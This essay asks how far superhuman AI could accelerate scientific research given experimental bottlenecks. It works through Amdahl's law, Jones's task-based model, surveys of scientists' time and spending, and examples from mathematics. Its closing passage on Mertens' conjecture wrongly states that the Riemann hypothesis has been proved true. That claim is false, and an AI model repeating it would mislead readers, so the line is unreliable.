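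*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, proposes to reduce the delays from experiments by running them faster, making them more efficient, running many in parallel and choosing the most useful ones first. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in one automated cycle, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also suggests making experiments smaller. For example, a physicist could drop a grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes over three seconds to fall from the tower, while a grain falls a tenth of a millimetre in less than five thousandths of a second, so the smaller experiment is about 750 times as fast. The grain can replace the weight because gravity acts on both in the same way. A dish of cells is also quicker to study than a patient, but it often responds differently to a drug.

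*Think Twice* cites the precedent of the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers came into use within six years. It estimates that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. But governments paid for an enormous amount of building and testing during the war, so the example shows that money and effort can speed up experiments but is weak evidence that thinking can replace them. *Think Twice* also supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but gives no example of this happening. The closest it comes is a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They already knew his face, so they needed only enough information to pick it out from the faces they remembered.

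Blekhman uses a more recent example to support the opposite conclusion. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. To go faster, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and put veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. That seems right, but it also means that months of waiting in an ordinary laboratory can be due to how the laboratory is organised, and organising a laboratory is largely cognitive work.

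Faster experiments can be less relevant. A reader of Blekhman's post pointed to Robin, a system that the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse developed to look for new treatments. Robin proposed an experiment on eye disease with cells taken directly from tissue, and the laboratory used a standard cell line instead because it was easier to get and quicker to work with.

*Think Twice* is least convincing on calendar time. It describes minds that run ten million times faster than ours and measure their calendar in microseconds. To such a mind, a cell culture that takes a day would seem to last about 27,000 years. The mind would have ample time to plan the experiment, but its speed would not make the cells grow any faster.

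### Simulations and what remains of Kelly's case

Simulation might avoid the wait for experiments, since a computer can run a model of a cell faster than the real cell operates. Kelly replies that a model can be faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that nothing could simulate every molecule of a human body as fast as the body runs. This is probably true, but few questions require so much detail. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while leaving out nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. Cells are harder to simulate because nobody knows, in general, what a model of a cell can safely leave out.

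Kelly also holds that testing a model takes as long as the process it describes. But researchers can test a model of ageing on the records of people whom doctors have already followed for decades. These records can't show what a new drug will do over thirty years, because nobody has taken it for that long.

The replies do not refute Kelly's main point, that reading cannot supply a fact that is neither recorded nor implied by recorded facts. Some experiments also have a minimum length, as the daraxonrasib trial did. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so Kelly's remarks about the day after a superhuman AI appears refute only people who expect immediate discoveries. His claim about the collider goes too far, since much smarter physicists might well find something new in collisions already recorded. His suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science matters most for the speed of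 science, but he gives no figure for it.

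## The view that the answer differs by field

A number theorist can work without a laboratory, while a particle physicist may have to wait years for an accelerator, so a single answer for all of science could be wrong about both. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei expects the answer to fall between two extremes and to vary by task and field. He doesn't believe that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days, because somebody must still build hardware and run experiments. He also doesn't believe that data and social obstacles limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

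His essay is about the years after what he calls powerful AI arrives. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It could operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to do.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei borrows from economics the idea of *marginal returns to intelligence*, which are how much more progress a little more intelligence brings when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Where the marginal returns to intelligence are low, something else is in short supply, and Amodei names five candidates.

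| Limit | Amodei's example | How intelligence might get round it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments must follow one another | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
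| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, and the tangle of reactions in human metabolism | Invent tools that isolate one effect, though these would hardly help with chaos |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials, and people's unwillingness to change their habits | Improve the trial system, or make trials on people less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

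Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first. He expects intelligence to work around more and more of them over time, though never all. For him, the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, and he tries to answer it for biology, where he used to work.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as better microscopes, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks a large supply of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years on this estimate.

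He has several reasons for thinking that talent is missing. The same few people often make more than one of the discoveries, which looks more like skill than luck. Many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, 25 years passed between the first reports of CRISPR in bacteria and its use for editing genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money was probably not the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

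This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we know which neglected projects succeeded but not how many equally clever ones failed. A scientist who has made one great discovery also finds it easier to get the equipment and colleagues for a second. Amodei himself presents the tenfold figure as a guess.

His reasons for not predicting more are easier to check. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both could mean a speed-up of about 100 times. This is because some experiments must follow one another. A million AI scientists could work through thousands of five-year chains of such experiments at once, but they could not finish any of them in one year.

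Clinical trials are an obvious difficulty for such a forecast, but Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Amodei thinks an effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. That would have been difficult even for a drug as effective as daraxonrasib, because of the minimum length of its trial. Doctors might, however, have seen its advantage over chemotherapy before they could observe the median survival.

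The forecast also assumes that AI much smarter than the "country of geniuses" would not make much difference. Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will reduce the returns. Readers of the essay objected that he doesn't justify this assumption or explain why AI should stop improving near the level of the best humans. AI far beyond that level could put many times more thought into each of his five limits than our civilisation has put into anything, and it's hard to be confident that it would overcome none of them. The objection is strong because Amodei himself argues that intelligence finds ways round limits. He would need to show that the first million geniuses would find most of those ways and that a greater intelligence would find few more.

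### Jones's model

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, offers a way to calculate such returns. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to one outcome, such as a drug for a particular cancer. People can do any of the tasks, and machines can do some of them. A machine here can be an AI, a microscope or a centrifuge. The speed of progress depends on three things:

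- the share of tasks that machines do
- how good the machines are at them
- how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest

A number called θ (theta) represents the last of these. If a project has *n* equally important tasks with outputs *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, then progress is proportional to

((*r*₁^θ + … + *r*ₙ^θ) / *n*)^(1/θ).

This is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. Suppose two tasks both start with an output of 1, and a machine raises the output of the first to a million.

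| θ | Kind of average | Progress, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary mean | About 500,000 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | About 2 |
| Towards −∞ | The smaller of the two | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero and does most of his calculations at −1, which gives a harmonic mean. Amdahl's law uses the same mean, because the time a job takes is the sum of the times of its parts.

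The model also gives a laboratory a fixed budget, which it divides to make progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only where that is cheaper than paying a person. In American and OECD statistics, about two-thirds of research spending goes on labour, so Jones sets the non-labour share of cost at one-third. This differs from the experimental share of cost because it excludes the wages of people at the bench and includes the price of computers.

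Suppose first that machines get better at the tasks they already do but take over no new ones. By Jones's formula, progress would be 1.7 times as fast if the machines were ten times as productive, 2.0 times as fast if they were a hundred times as productive, and at most 2.25 times as fast however productive they became. Each 1% improvement in the machines would at first speed up progress by a third of 1%, and later improvements would add less.

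The model produces the diminishing returns that Amodei assumes, but only because it holds fixed the set of tasks that machines can do. His critics expect greater intelligence to enlarge that set, and Jones's results change greatly when the set grows. The table shows the maximum speedup in progress that could occur at θ = −1 if machines' productivity at various tasks became unlimited.

| Tasks at which machines become unlimitedly productive | Share of the original cost that remains | Cap if spending on the remaining tasks stays the same | Cap if the freed money moves to them |
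|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| All the non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| All of those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| All of those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 times | 225 times |
| Half of the non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 4.3 times | 18 times |

Jones gives the first four figures in the right-hand column, and the rest of the table follows from his formulas. The cap of 225 requires telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings to become productive without limit along with the AI. If half of the non-labour tasks stay as they are, the cap falls to 18, and Jones warns that the highest multiples would then be out of reach.

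### Where money buys speed

Amdahl's law gives a cap of 10 when 90% of a job takes no time, far below 225. A small part of the difference arises because Jones's 90% refers only to human tasks, which make up two-thirds of the cost. A tenth of two-thirds is one-fifteenth, so the cap by Amdahl's reasoning would be 15.

The rest of the gain comes from the budget. Once the other tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend all its money on the last fifteenth, which then receives 15 times as much as before and, in the model, produces 15 times as much. Multiplying the two gains gives 15 × 15, or 225. At θ = −1, every cap in the right-hand column is the square of the one beside it.

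This second gain exists only where more money makes research faster. A chemistry group with 15 times the budget could hire more technicians and make perhaps 15 times as many compounds a month. The doctors who tested daraxonrasib could have enrolled 15 times as many patients and measured its benefit more precisely, but they would have had to follow them for just as long. The lower caps are the better guide for research that has to wait for slow processes. Even where money helps, wages may rise if every laboratory tries to hire bench scientists at once. Jones treats wages and prices as fixed, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so if AI changes all of them.

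### How many tasks AI must take over

Jones also asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, which is close to Amodei's forecast for biology. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half the tasks people now do in the field. Below that threshold, no increase in machine productivity would be enough. If AI took over 60% of the tasks, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive as they are today, but at 80% they would need to become only ten times as productive. A tenfold gain therefore depends more on AI doing a wider range of tasks than on it doing a few of them extremely well.

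Amodei says his AI would be a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, not just a tool for analysing data. But if the AI directs an experiment that a person carries out, Jones still counts the bench work as a human task. Whether biology passes the threshold therefore depends on how much of biologists' work is cognitive and how much of the rest robots can do. Amodei might answer that a new tool changes what the tasks are, as when sequencing machines replaced years of work by hand. Jones's model cannot directly represent an experiment that becomes unnecessary.

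Jones expects the gain from a superintelligence to depend on how much of a field's work is cognitive. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, Jones thinks it could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, the gain might be modest. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect returns to vary by field, and they contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few anomalies for a new theory to explain. They also find that the benefit varies by stage of research. AI helps a great deal with design, as AlphaFold does, and more subtly with finding good questions.

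In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) compares research to a corridor of closed doors. Each scientist knows only a short stretch of it, because nobody can master more than a small part of current knowledge. An AI that has read everything can suggest doors to open anywhere along the corridor. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. But opening a door is often only the start of a project, since somebody must still find out whether a proposed material is useful.

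### The evidence for θ

These calculations all depend on θ, and small changes to it have large effects when few tasks remain. At θ = −1/2, the cap of 2.25 rises to 3.4 and the cap of 225 rises to 3,375. At θ = −2, the same caps fall to 1.8 and 58.

Jones's most direct evidence for −1 is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them, and the median was about −1. However, their estimates come from differences among the people who did the work, not the machines, so they measure how the contributions of stronger and weaker researchers combine. A slow experiment may hold back a fast AI more or less than a weak colleague holds back a strong one. Jones notes the difference and correctly answers that the same method of analysis applies to both, but the method could still give a different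 value of θ for machines.

He also argues from experience. A large statistical regression that would take him a lifetime by hand takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding has not improved at anything like that rate. The economist Bronwyn Hall makes a similar point about particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. These cases are good evidence against a θ near 1, but they can't easily distinguish −1 from −1/2, because the estimate also depends on how much of the work the computers took over. New tools can also create new tasks for people.

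If θ is negative, most AI test scores are misleading measures of research ability. A score is usually the percentage of questions an AI answers correctly, which is an ordinary mean. That suits an exam, where a brilliant answer to one question can make up for a wrong answer to another. But a rocket with nine perfectly designed parts may still explode if the tenth is designed badly. Jones suggests that researchers instead list the tasks in a real project, compare how well and how cheaply people and AI do each one, and vary the inputs to estimate θ for that kind of work.

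His smaller figures would still be important. If AI raised productivity growth by 44%, from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But this assumes the gain is spread across the economy. Rapid progress in only a few fields may help less, because people who no longer die of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia.

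### When reasoning is no longer scarce

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that can be done on a computer, and asks what would then limit science. He argues that hypotheses, software and analyses would become abundant, while four other things would become scarce by comparison: the selection of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, validation of claims, and decisions by institutions that can be held accountable for them. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion".

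DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The programme selects six to make, but the instrument that tests them has time for only two. Scientists then have to check the measurements against calibration records and each sample's history before they can claim success. Finally, a project leader may have to choose between the material that scientists would learn the most from and the one needed for an urgent mission.

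Even if the agents proposed a million compositions, the instrument could still take only two. Better reasoning could improve the choice of those two, but DeBardeleben sees a danger in relying on it, because projects that each look sensible may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. He would therefore reserve some instrument time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the whole programme.

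He expects the change to reach mathematics and computing first, where searching for answers and checking them can both happen inside a computer. One sign of it is how often contributors have replaced records in a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a set number of steps apart. In 2026, they had done so 192 times by 7 October, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that earlier records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause.

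A serious objection is that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable AI should make them easy too. DeBardeleben accepts that AI can improve both, but replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something inference cannot supply. A model has no access to a measurement nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

The reply is sound, but it leaves fewer than four separate scarcities. Choosing six materials out of 40 on the basis of simulations is reasoning, and so is checking a proof. Selection and validation therefore stay scarce only to the extent that they need new data or someone's authority. Authority is also easier to extend than instrument time, because a laboratory can grant permission in an afternoon but needs longer to make a second instrument. DeBardeleben would let agents run low-risk experiments without approval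 and give them more freedom as they prove reliable.

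## How much of research is experiment, field by field

Applying Amdahl's law or Jones's model to a field requires a figure for how much of the field's work is experiment. Few people have tried to measure this, and nobody seems to have surveyed scientists across many fields about it. The available evidence is a handful of surveys, task lists and accounts, most of them compiled for other purposes. Some count hours, others tasks or dollars, so their results can differ even for the same laboratory.

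### Hours

*Time allocation in neuroscience research*, a Pearson Lab blog post, reports the most direct measurement. It describes a one-question survey sent to colleagues in two university departments to check a claim in some teaching notes that neuroscientists spend more time on data analysis than on anything else. About 95 people divided their research time among designing experiments, piloting them, collecting data, analysing data, writing up results and getting papers through review. The median share was 26% for analysis and 24% for collection.

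Piloting also happens in the laboratory, so the experimental share of time is somewhat above 24%. Answers varied most for data collection and analysis. The survey had no question about subfields, but the author suspects that people who scan brains spend less time gathering data and more time analysing it than molecular neuroscientists do.

Respondents who spent a larger share of their time on design tended to spend a smaller share on collecting data (correlation −0.38). Part of this correlation arises because the shares must add up to 100%, so more time on one activity leaves less for the others. If the six shares were random, any two would have a correlation of −0.2 (the post gives −0.14). The rest could be because careful planning reduces the time needed for experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, or because some kinds of neuroscience need more planning and less measurement.

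A much larger survey, *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023), does not separate experiment from thinking. It covers 4,357 professors at about 150 American universities, or 3.3% of those contacted. The professors expected to work about 50 hours a week, which they divided into research, fundraising, teaching, administration, clinical work and everything else. Research includes running an experiment, supervising someone else's and working on a theorem. The professors also reported whether their research was more about generating hypotheses or testing them, but testing a hypothesis doesn't always require an experiment, because a scientist can use existing data.

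### The closure of laboratories in 2020

In the spring of 2020, universities in the United States and Europe closed their laboratories because of COVID-19, while their staff kept working from home. This was the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much each field depends on laboratory work. Mathematicians could continue their research without the laboratories that chemists needed.

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey, sent out on 13 April 2020, that 4,535 professors and other lead researchers completed within a week. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24%. Research time fell by 30–40% in biochemistry, biology, chemistry and chemical engineering, and fell least in mathematics and statistics, computer science and economics. The difference between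 fields was as much as fourfold, so the least affected field lost roughly 10%.

Mathematicians had no laboratories to lose, so their lost hours roughly measure the lockdown's other effects on research. Subtracting that 10% from the figures for the bench sciences leaves 20–30% of research time lost to laboratory closures. This is close to the neuroscientists' 24%, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Lead researchers spend much of their time directing other people's experiments, which they could partly do from home, so the fall in their hours probably understates how much of their laboratories' time goes to experiments.

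Korbel and Stegle (2020), in *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life scientists*, reached more bench scientists. Of their 881 respondents, 72% were trainees, 62% called themselves experimentalists and 34% computational biologists. About 73% of the experimentalists had lost some of their work, against 31% of the computational biologists. (The article links these figures to losses of one to six months, but only 25% of all respondents reported losses that large, while 57% had lost some work.) Only 10% of experimentalists and 29% of computational biologists thought they were at least 80% as productive as usual, although most of the computational biologists could do their usual work on a laptop.

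*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, the published version of the survey by Myers and colleagues, found that having a child aged five or under was associated with a 17% larger fall in research time, other things being equal. This was about as large as the effect of working in a laboratory field. The difference between fields remained after adjusting for children, gender, career stage and funding. Korbel and Stegle made no such adjustment, and a larger share of the women than of the men in their survey were experimentalists, so part of the difference they found may be due to childcare.

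More surprisingly, Myers and colleagues found that the closure of a scientist's own institution played "virtually no role" once they held everything else constant. If closed laboratories caused the fall in the bench sciences, closure should have mattered. One explanation is that 91% of respondents said their institution had closed, which left few at open institutions for comparison. Myers and colleagues also seem to have estimated a single effect of closure across all fields. Averaging across fields would hide the large difference a closed building makes to a chemist, because it makes little difference to an economist.

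The loss of research time also varied much less between fields than between people in the same field. Field averages had a standard deviation of 7.4%, while individuals varied around their field's average with a standard deviation of 50.5%, so field accounts for only about 2% of the total variation. A typical chemist lost more research time than a typical mathematician, but knowing someone's field would hardly have helped predict their loss.

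The sample may not be typical either. Only 1.6% of the invited scientists responded. Many invitations probably went to spam folders, and people whose work had changed dramatically may have been more willing to reply. *COVID-19 and the academy* surveyed American university scientists and used weights to make its sample more representative. In that survey, 71% named disruption of laboratory work as a major negative effect. This supports the view that laboratories mattered, but it doesn't measure how many hours scientists spend in them.

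### Working from the backlog

Experimenters also changed what they did. In Korbel and Stegle's survey, 43% of life scientists were spending more time on data analysis and 45% on writing papers or theses. A biologist who replaced ten hours at the bench with ten hours of writing would report no fall in research time, even though she had stopped experimenting. The 2020 surveys therefore measured how much research people could find to do without a laboratory for a month or two. Scientists were using results they already had, so they could not have gone on like this for years.

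In a second survey, in January 2021, Gao, Yin and colleagues found that scientists' total working hours were only about 4% below their pre-pandemic level (*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, 2021). But among scientists who were not studying COVID-19, new publications had fallen by 9% in 2020, submissions by 15% and new projects by 36%, from three per scientist in a normal year to about two. Gao and colleagues think many of these scientists were writing up finished research or returning to old data.

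The fall in new projects was about the same in nearly every field, and mathematicians also started fewer, so the cause was probably something that all scientists shared. The fall is therefore weak evidence that new projects need new experiments. Fewer chance meetings may have been one cause. On papers about subjects other than COVID-19, the proportion of co-authors who had never published together before fell by about 5%. Closed laboratories may also have stopped some projects from starting, but this survey doesn't show how much of the fall they caused.

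### Tasks

One can also list the tasks a job involves instead of asking people how they spend their time. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* does this for medical scientists, using 14 tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, judged that six of the tasks need only abstract reasoning, in which it includes writing and coding. Only one of these six, setting standards for drug doses and manufacturing, is among the five most important tasks. The six make up 43% of the tasks, or 40% when each task is weighted by its importance score.

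Epoch AI wanted to know what reasoning models could automate, so the other eight tasks are not all experiments. They include planning and directing studies, which is mostly cognitive work, though it also takes persistence and coordination with other people. Four of the 14 clearly need contact with the physical world:

- handling toxic materials safely
- evaluating the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms
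- preparing and analysing samples of tissue
- using equipment such as electron microscopes

Another three tasks, such as investigating the cause of a disease, could involve either a laboratory or a database. On this count, the experimental share is between 29% and 50%.

Epoch AI also used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required only abstract reasoning, skilled computer use, or physical presence. Epoch AI concludes that much of research involves handling physical things or working independently through long, complicated projects. Only the need for physical presence bears on the experimental share, because a long project at a computer is still cognitive work.

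The labels are based on a language model's interpretation of one-line job descriptions, not on observation of people at work. One critic of the article objected that it treats tasks as either automated or not, and so neglects what people and AI can do together. Planning a study might go much faster with AI even if a person remains in charge. The list of tasks also omits how long each one takes. Following safety procedures has the highest importance score of the 14 tasks, but it probably takes up little of a medical scientist's day.

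### Money

Jones takes labour to be about two-thirds of research spending. American universities report a lower figure to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government body that tracks research spending. The table uses the 2024 financial year totals from NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost*.

| Type of cost | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
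|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 51.5 | 44% |
| Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration | 26.2 | 22% |
| Other direct costs, such as supplies and travel | 25.5 | 22% |
| Money passed on to other institutions | 10.5 | 9% |
| Major equipment | 3.6 | 3% |
| Software | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The two figures are compatible. Pay is 64% of spending when indirect costs and the money that universities pass on are excluded. Pay's share of the total has also been fairly steady. It was 42% in 2010, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

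But some of this pay is for running experiments. Suppose a laboratory divided its time like the neuroscientists and its direct spending like the average university. Out of every $100, it would spend $64 on pay and $36 on equipment and other direct costs. About $15 of the pay, or 24%, would be for the hours that go to collecting data. If the $15 and the $36 both count as experimental, experiments would take up 24% of the laboratory's time but about 50% of its direct spending.

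Equipment spending is a poor substitute for either measure. According to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment, by R&D field, source of funds*, universities spent $134 million on equipment for computer science in 2023 and $149 million on equipment for the earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences. Computer science received 4.1% of all equipment spending that year and, by NCSES's figures, 3.4% of all university research spending in 2024. Although the years differ, computer scientists evidently don't buy less equipment than other researchers relative to total research spending, presumably because much of what they buy is computers. Equipment spending also leaves out small instruments, chemicals and laboratory animals, which don't count as major equipment.

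The differences between fields are clearer among companies. According to official figures reported in the trade magazine Site Selection, pay makes up 55% of research costs at very small American businesses overall, but 39% in manufacturing and 80% in the information sector. Manufacturing research evidently requires much more spending on things other than people, although some of this may go on computing or rent.

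### Published guesses

Some authors have simply estimated the shares. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "virtual" and "physical" work for 15 fields, with a ratio of the two for each. In chemistry, virtual work includes modelling molecules and physical work includes synthesis. Zhang and colleagues say the ratios show "general tendencies rather than precise quantitative measurements". The table lists both kinds of work for every field, even mathematics, where the physical work is "data collection, verification, demonstration". They propose combining AI with robots that could do research in any field, and use the table to show that such a system would need both AI and robots.

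Duraisamy guesses that 90% of the work in pure mathematics is cognitive, and 30% in commercial aviation. The rest includes more than experiments, because he divides the obstacles to progress into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. In aviation, the remaining 70% includes building factories, retraining pilots and replacing fleets, so the experimental share must be lower than 70%, perhaps much lower.

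### The figures side by side

| Field | What the figure measures | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Time spent collecting data (median) | 24% | Leaves out piloting; about 95 replies |
| Biochemistry, biology, chemistry | Fall in research time in 2020 | 30–40% | Includes childcare; hides the switch to writing |
| Mathematics, computing, economics | Fall in research time in 2020 | About 10% at the lowest | Hardly any of it due to laboratories |
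| Medical science | Tasks that need physical contact | 29–50% | Ignores how long tasks take |
| Manufacturing, very small firms | Research costs other than pay | 61% | Leaves out pay for bench work |
| Information, very small firms | Research costs other than pay | 20% | Includes computers |
| Pure mathematics | Obstacles that AI can't address | 10% | A guess |
| Commercial aviation | Obstacles that AI can't address | 70% | A guess; includes factories and fleets |

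These figures support a ranking, with mathematics and software at one end and the laboratory sciences and manufacturing at the other, but not precise percentages. Broad labels also hide differences within fields. Myers and colleagues treat physics as one field, although a string theorist's working day is more like a mathematician's than like that of a physicist who builds lasers.

Amdahl's law is easiest to apply to the neuroscience row, because its figure is a share of time. Suppose AI makes everything except collecting data ten times faster. The 24% of time spent collecting data stays the same and the other 76% shrinks to 7.6%, so research takes 31.6% of the time it took before and goes 3.2 times as fast. If everything else took no time, the speedup would reach its limit of 1/0.24, or about 4.2 times. If piloting took another 10% of the time and could not be sped up either, the limit would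 fall to 2.9 times.

Even these limits assume that the activities happen one after another, but a student can analyse Monday's recordings while a colleague makes Tuesday's. If analysis already keeps up with the recordings, speeding it up saves working hours but does not finish the project sooner. Applying the law requires knowing which steps determine the completion date, and the survey measures only hours of work.

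### From effort to progress

Neuroscientists need recordings to analyse, and they learn nothing from recordings until they analyse them. Because collecting data and thinking each make the other more useful, a discovery can't be divided into a share from each. It would therefore be a mistake to credit 24% of their discoveries to collecting data and 76% to thinking.

The shares would also change if thinking became much faster. In the worked example, collecting data takes up 24% of the original time but 76% of the new total, even though the amount of experimentation is unchanged. Doubling the speed of thinking from there would make the research only about 14% faster. A survey taken before the change would therefore greatly overstate what further improvements in AI could achieve.

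If thinking became cheaper, scientists would use more of it for each experiment. Economists measure such responses with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same number held for thinking and experiments, and thinking became 100 times cheaper, laboratories would use about 25 times as much thinking per experiment, since 100^0.7 is about 25. Their spending on thinking relative to experiments would still fall to about a quarter of its earlier level, so a budget that began as an even split would end with about 80% going to experiments.

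If the elasticity were 1.3, the result would be reversed, and 80% of the budget would go to thinking because laboratories would replace many experiments with reasoning. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of this number, even for AI research. The elasticity is probably higher for a chemist choosing which compound to make than for a doctor running a survival trial.

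## Mathematics and machine-learning research, where experiments run on computers

When universities closed their laboratories in 2020, mathematicians lost less research time than almost anyone else. But they do experiments too, mostly on computers. They calculate many cases, notice a pattern and then try to prove that it always holds. This is cognitive work, but as in laboratory work, a pattern that fits every case so far may fail in the next one.

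### Experiments with numbers

In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, found a new formula for π by an integer-relation search. Such a search takes a list of numbers, each calculated to many decimal places, and looks for whole numbers to multiply them by so that the results add up to zero. Here the list included π and sums of the form

*S*ⱼ = 1/*j* + 1/(16 × (8 + *j*)) + 1/(16² × (16 + *j*)) + …

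The search gave π = 4*S*₁ − 2*S*₄ − *S*₅ − *S*₆. One term of each sum gives 3.13333, two terms give 3.14142 and three give 3.14159.

A match like this could be a coincidence. With π and eight such sums on the list, there are about 800 billion ways to choose multipliers between −10 and 10, and one of the resulting totals would probably fall within about a ten-billionth of zero by luck. Agreement to a hundred decimal places could not plausibly be luck, but it would still not be a proof. The proof came afterwards and takes a few lines of calculus, which show that each sum equals an integral and that the four integrals together come to exactly π. The formula lets a computer find a distant digit of π in base 16 without calculating the digits before it.

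Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer found a conjecture in tables they computed at Cambridge around 1960. They were studying elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2*x*, and wanted to know how many solutions these equations have in fractions. For each prime *p*, they counted the solutions when only remainders on division by *p* matter, a number usually close to *p*. They divided each count by *p* and multiplied the results for all primes up to a limit *X*. The product seemed to grow like (log *X*)^*r*, where *r* is the number of independent families of fractional solutions. Mathematicians have proved important cases of the conjecture, which became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

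The Mertens conjecture shows how far such evidence can mislead. It concerns a function that assigns a whole number the value 0 if some square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise, the value is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the sum of the values from 1 to *n* stays between −√*n* and √*n* for every *n* above 1. Computers have confirmed this for every *n* up to 10^16, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Nobody has found a number at which it fails, though one must exist below e^(1.59 × 10^40), which has about 7 × 10^39 digits.

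Ten million billion successful checks give no evidence against the hypothesis that the conjecture first fails at some far larger number, because that hypothesis predicts every one of those successes as well as the conjecture does.

Mertens' conjecture, if true, would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of Riemann's function, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on a single line. The Riemann hypothesis also had numerical support. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed in 2021 that trillions of zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians needed proofs to learn that Mertens' conjecture was false and the Riemann hypothesis was true.

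### Answers that are easy to check

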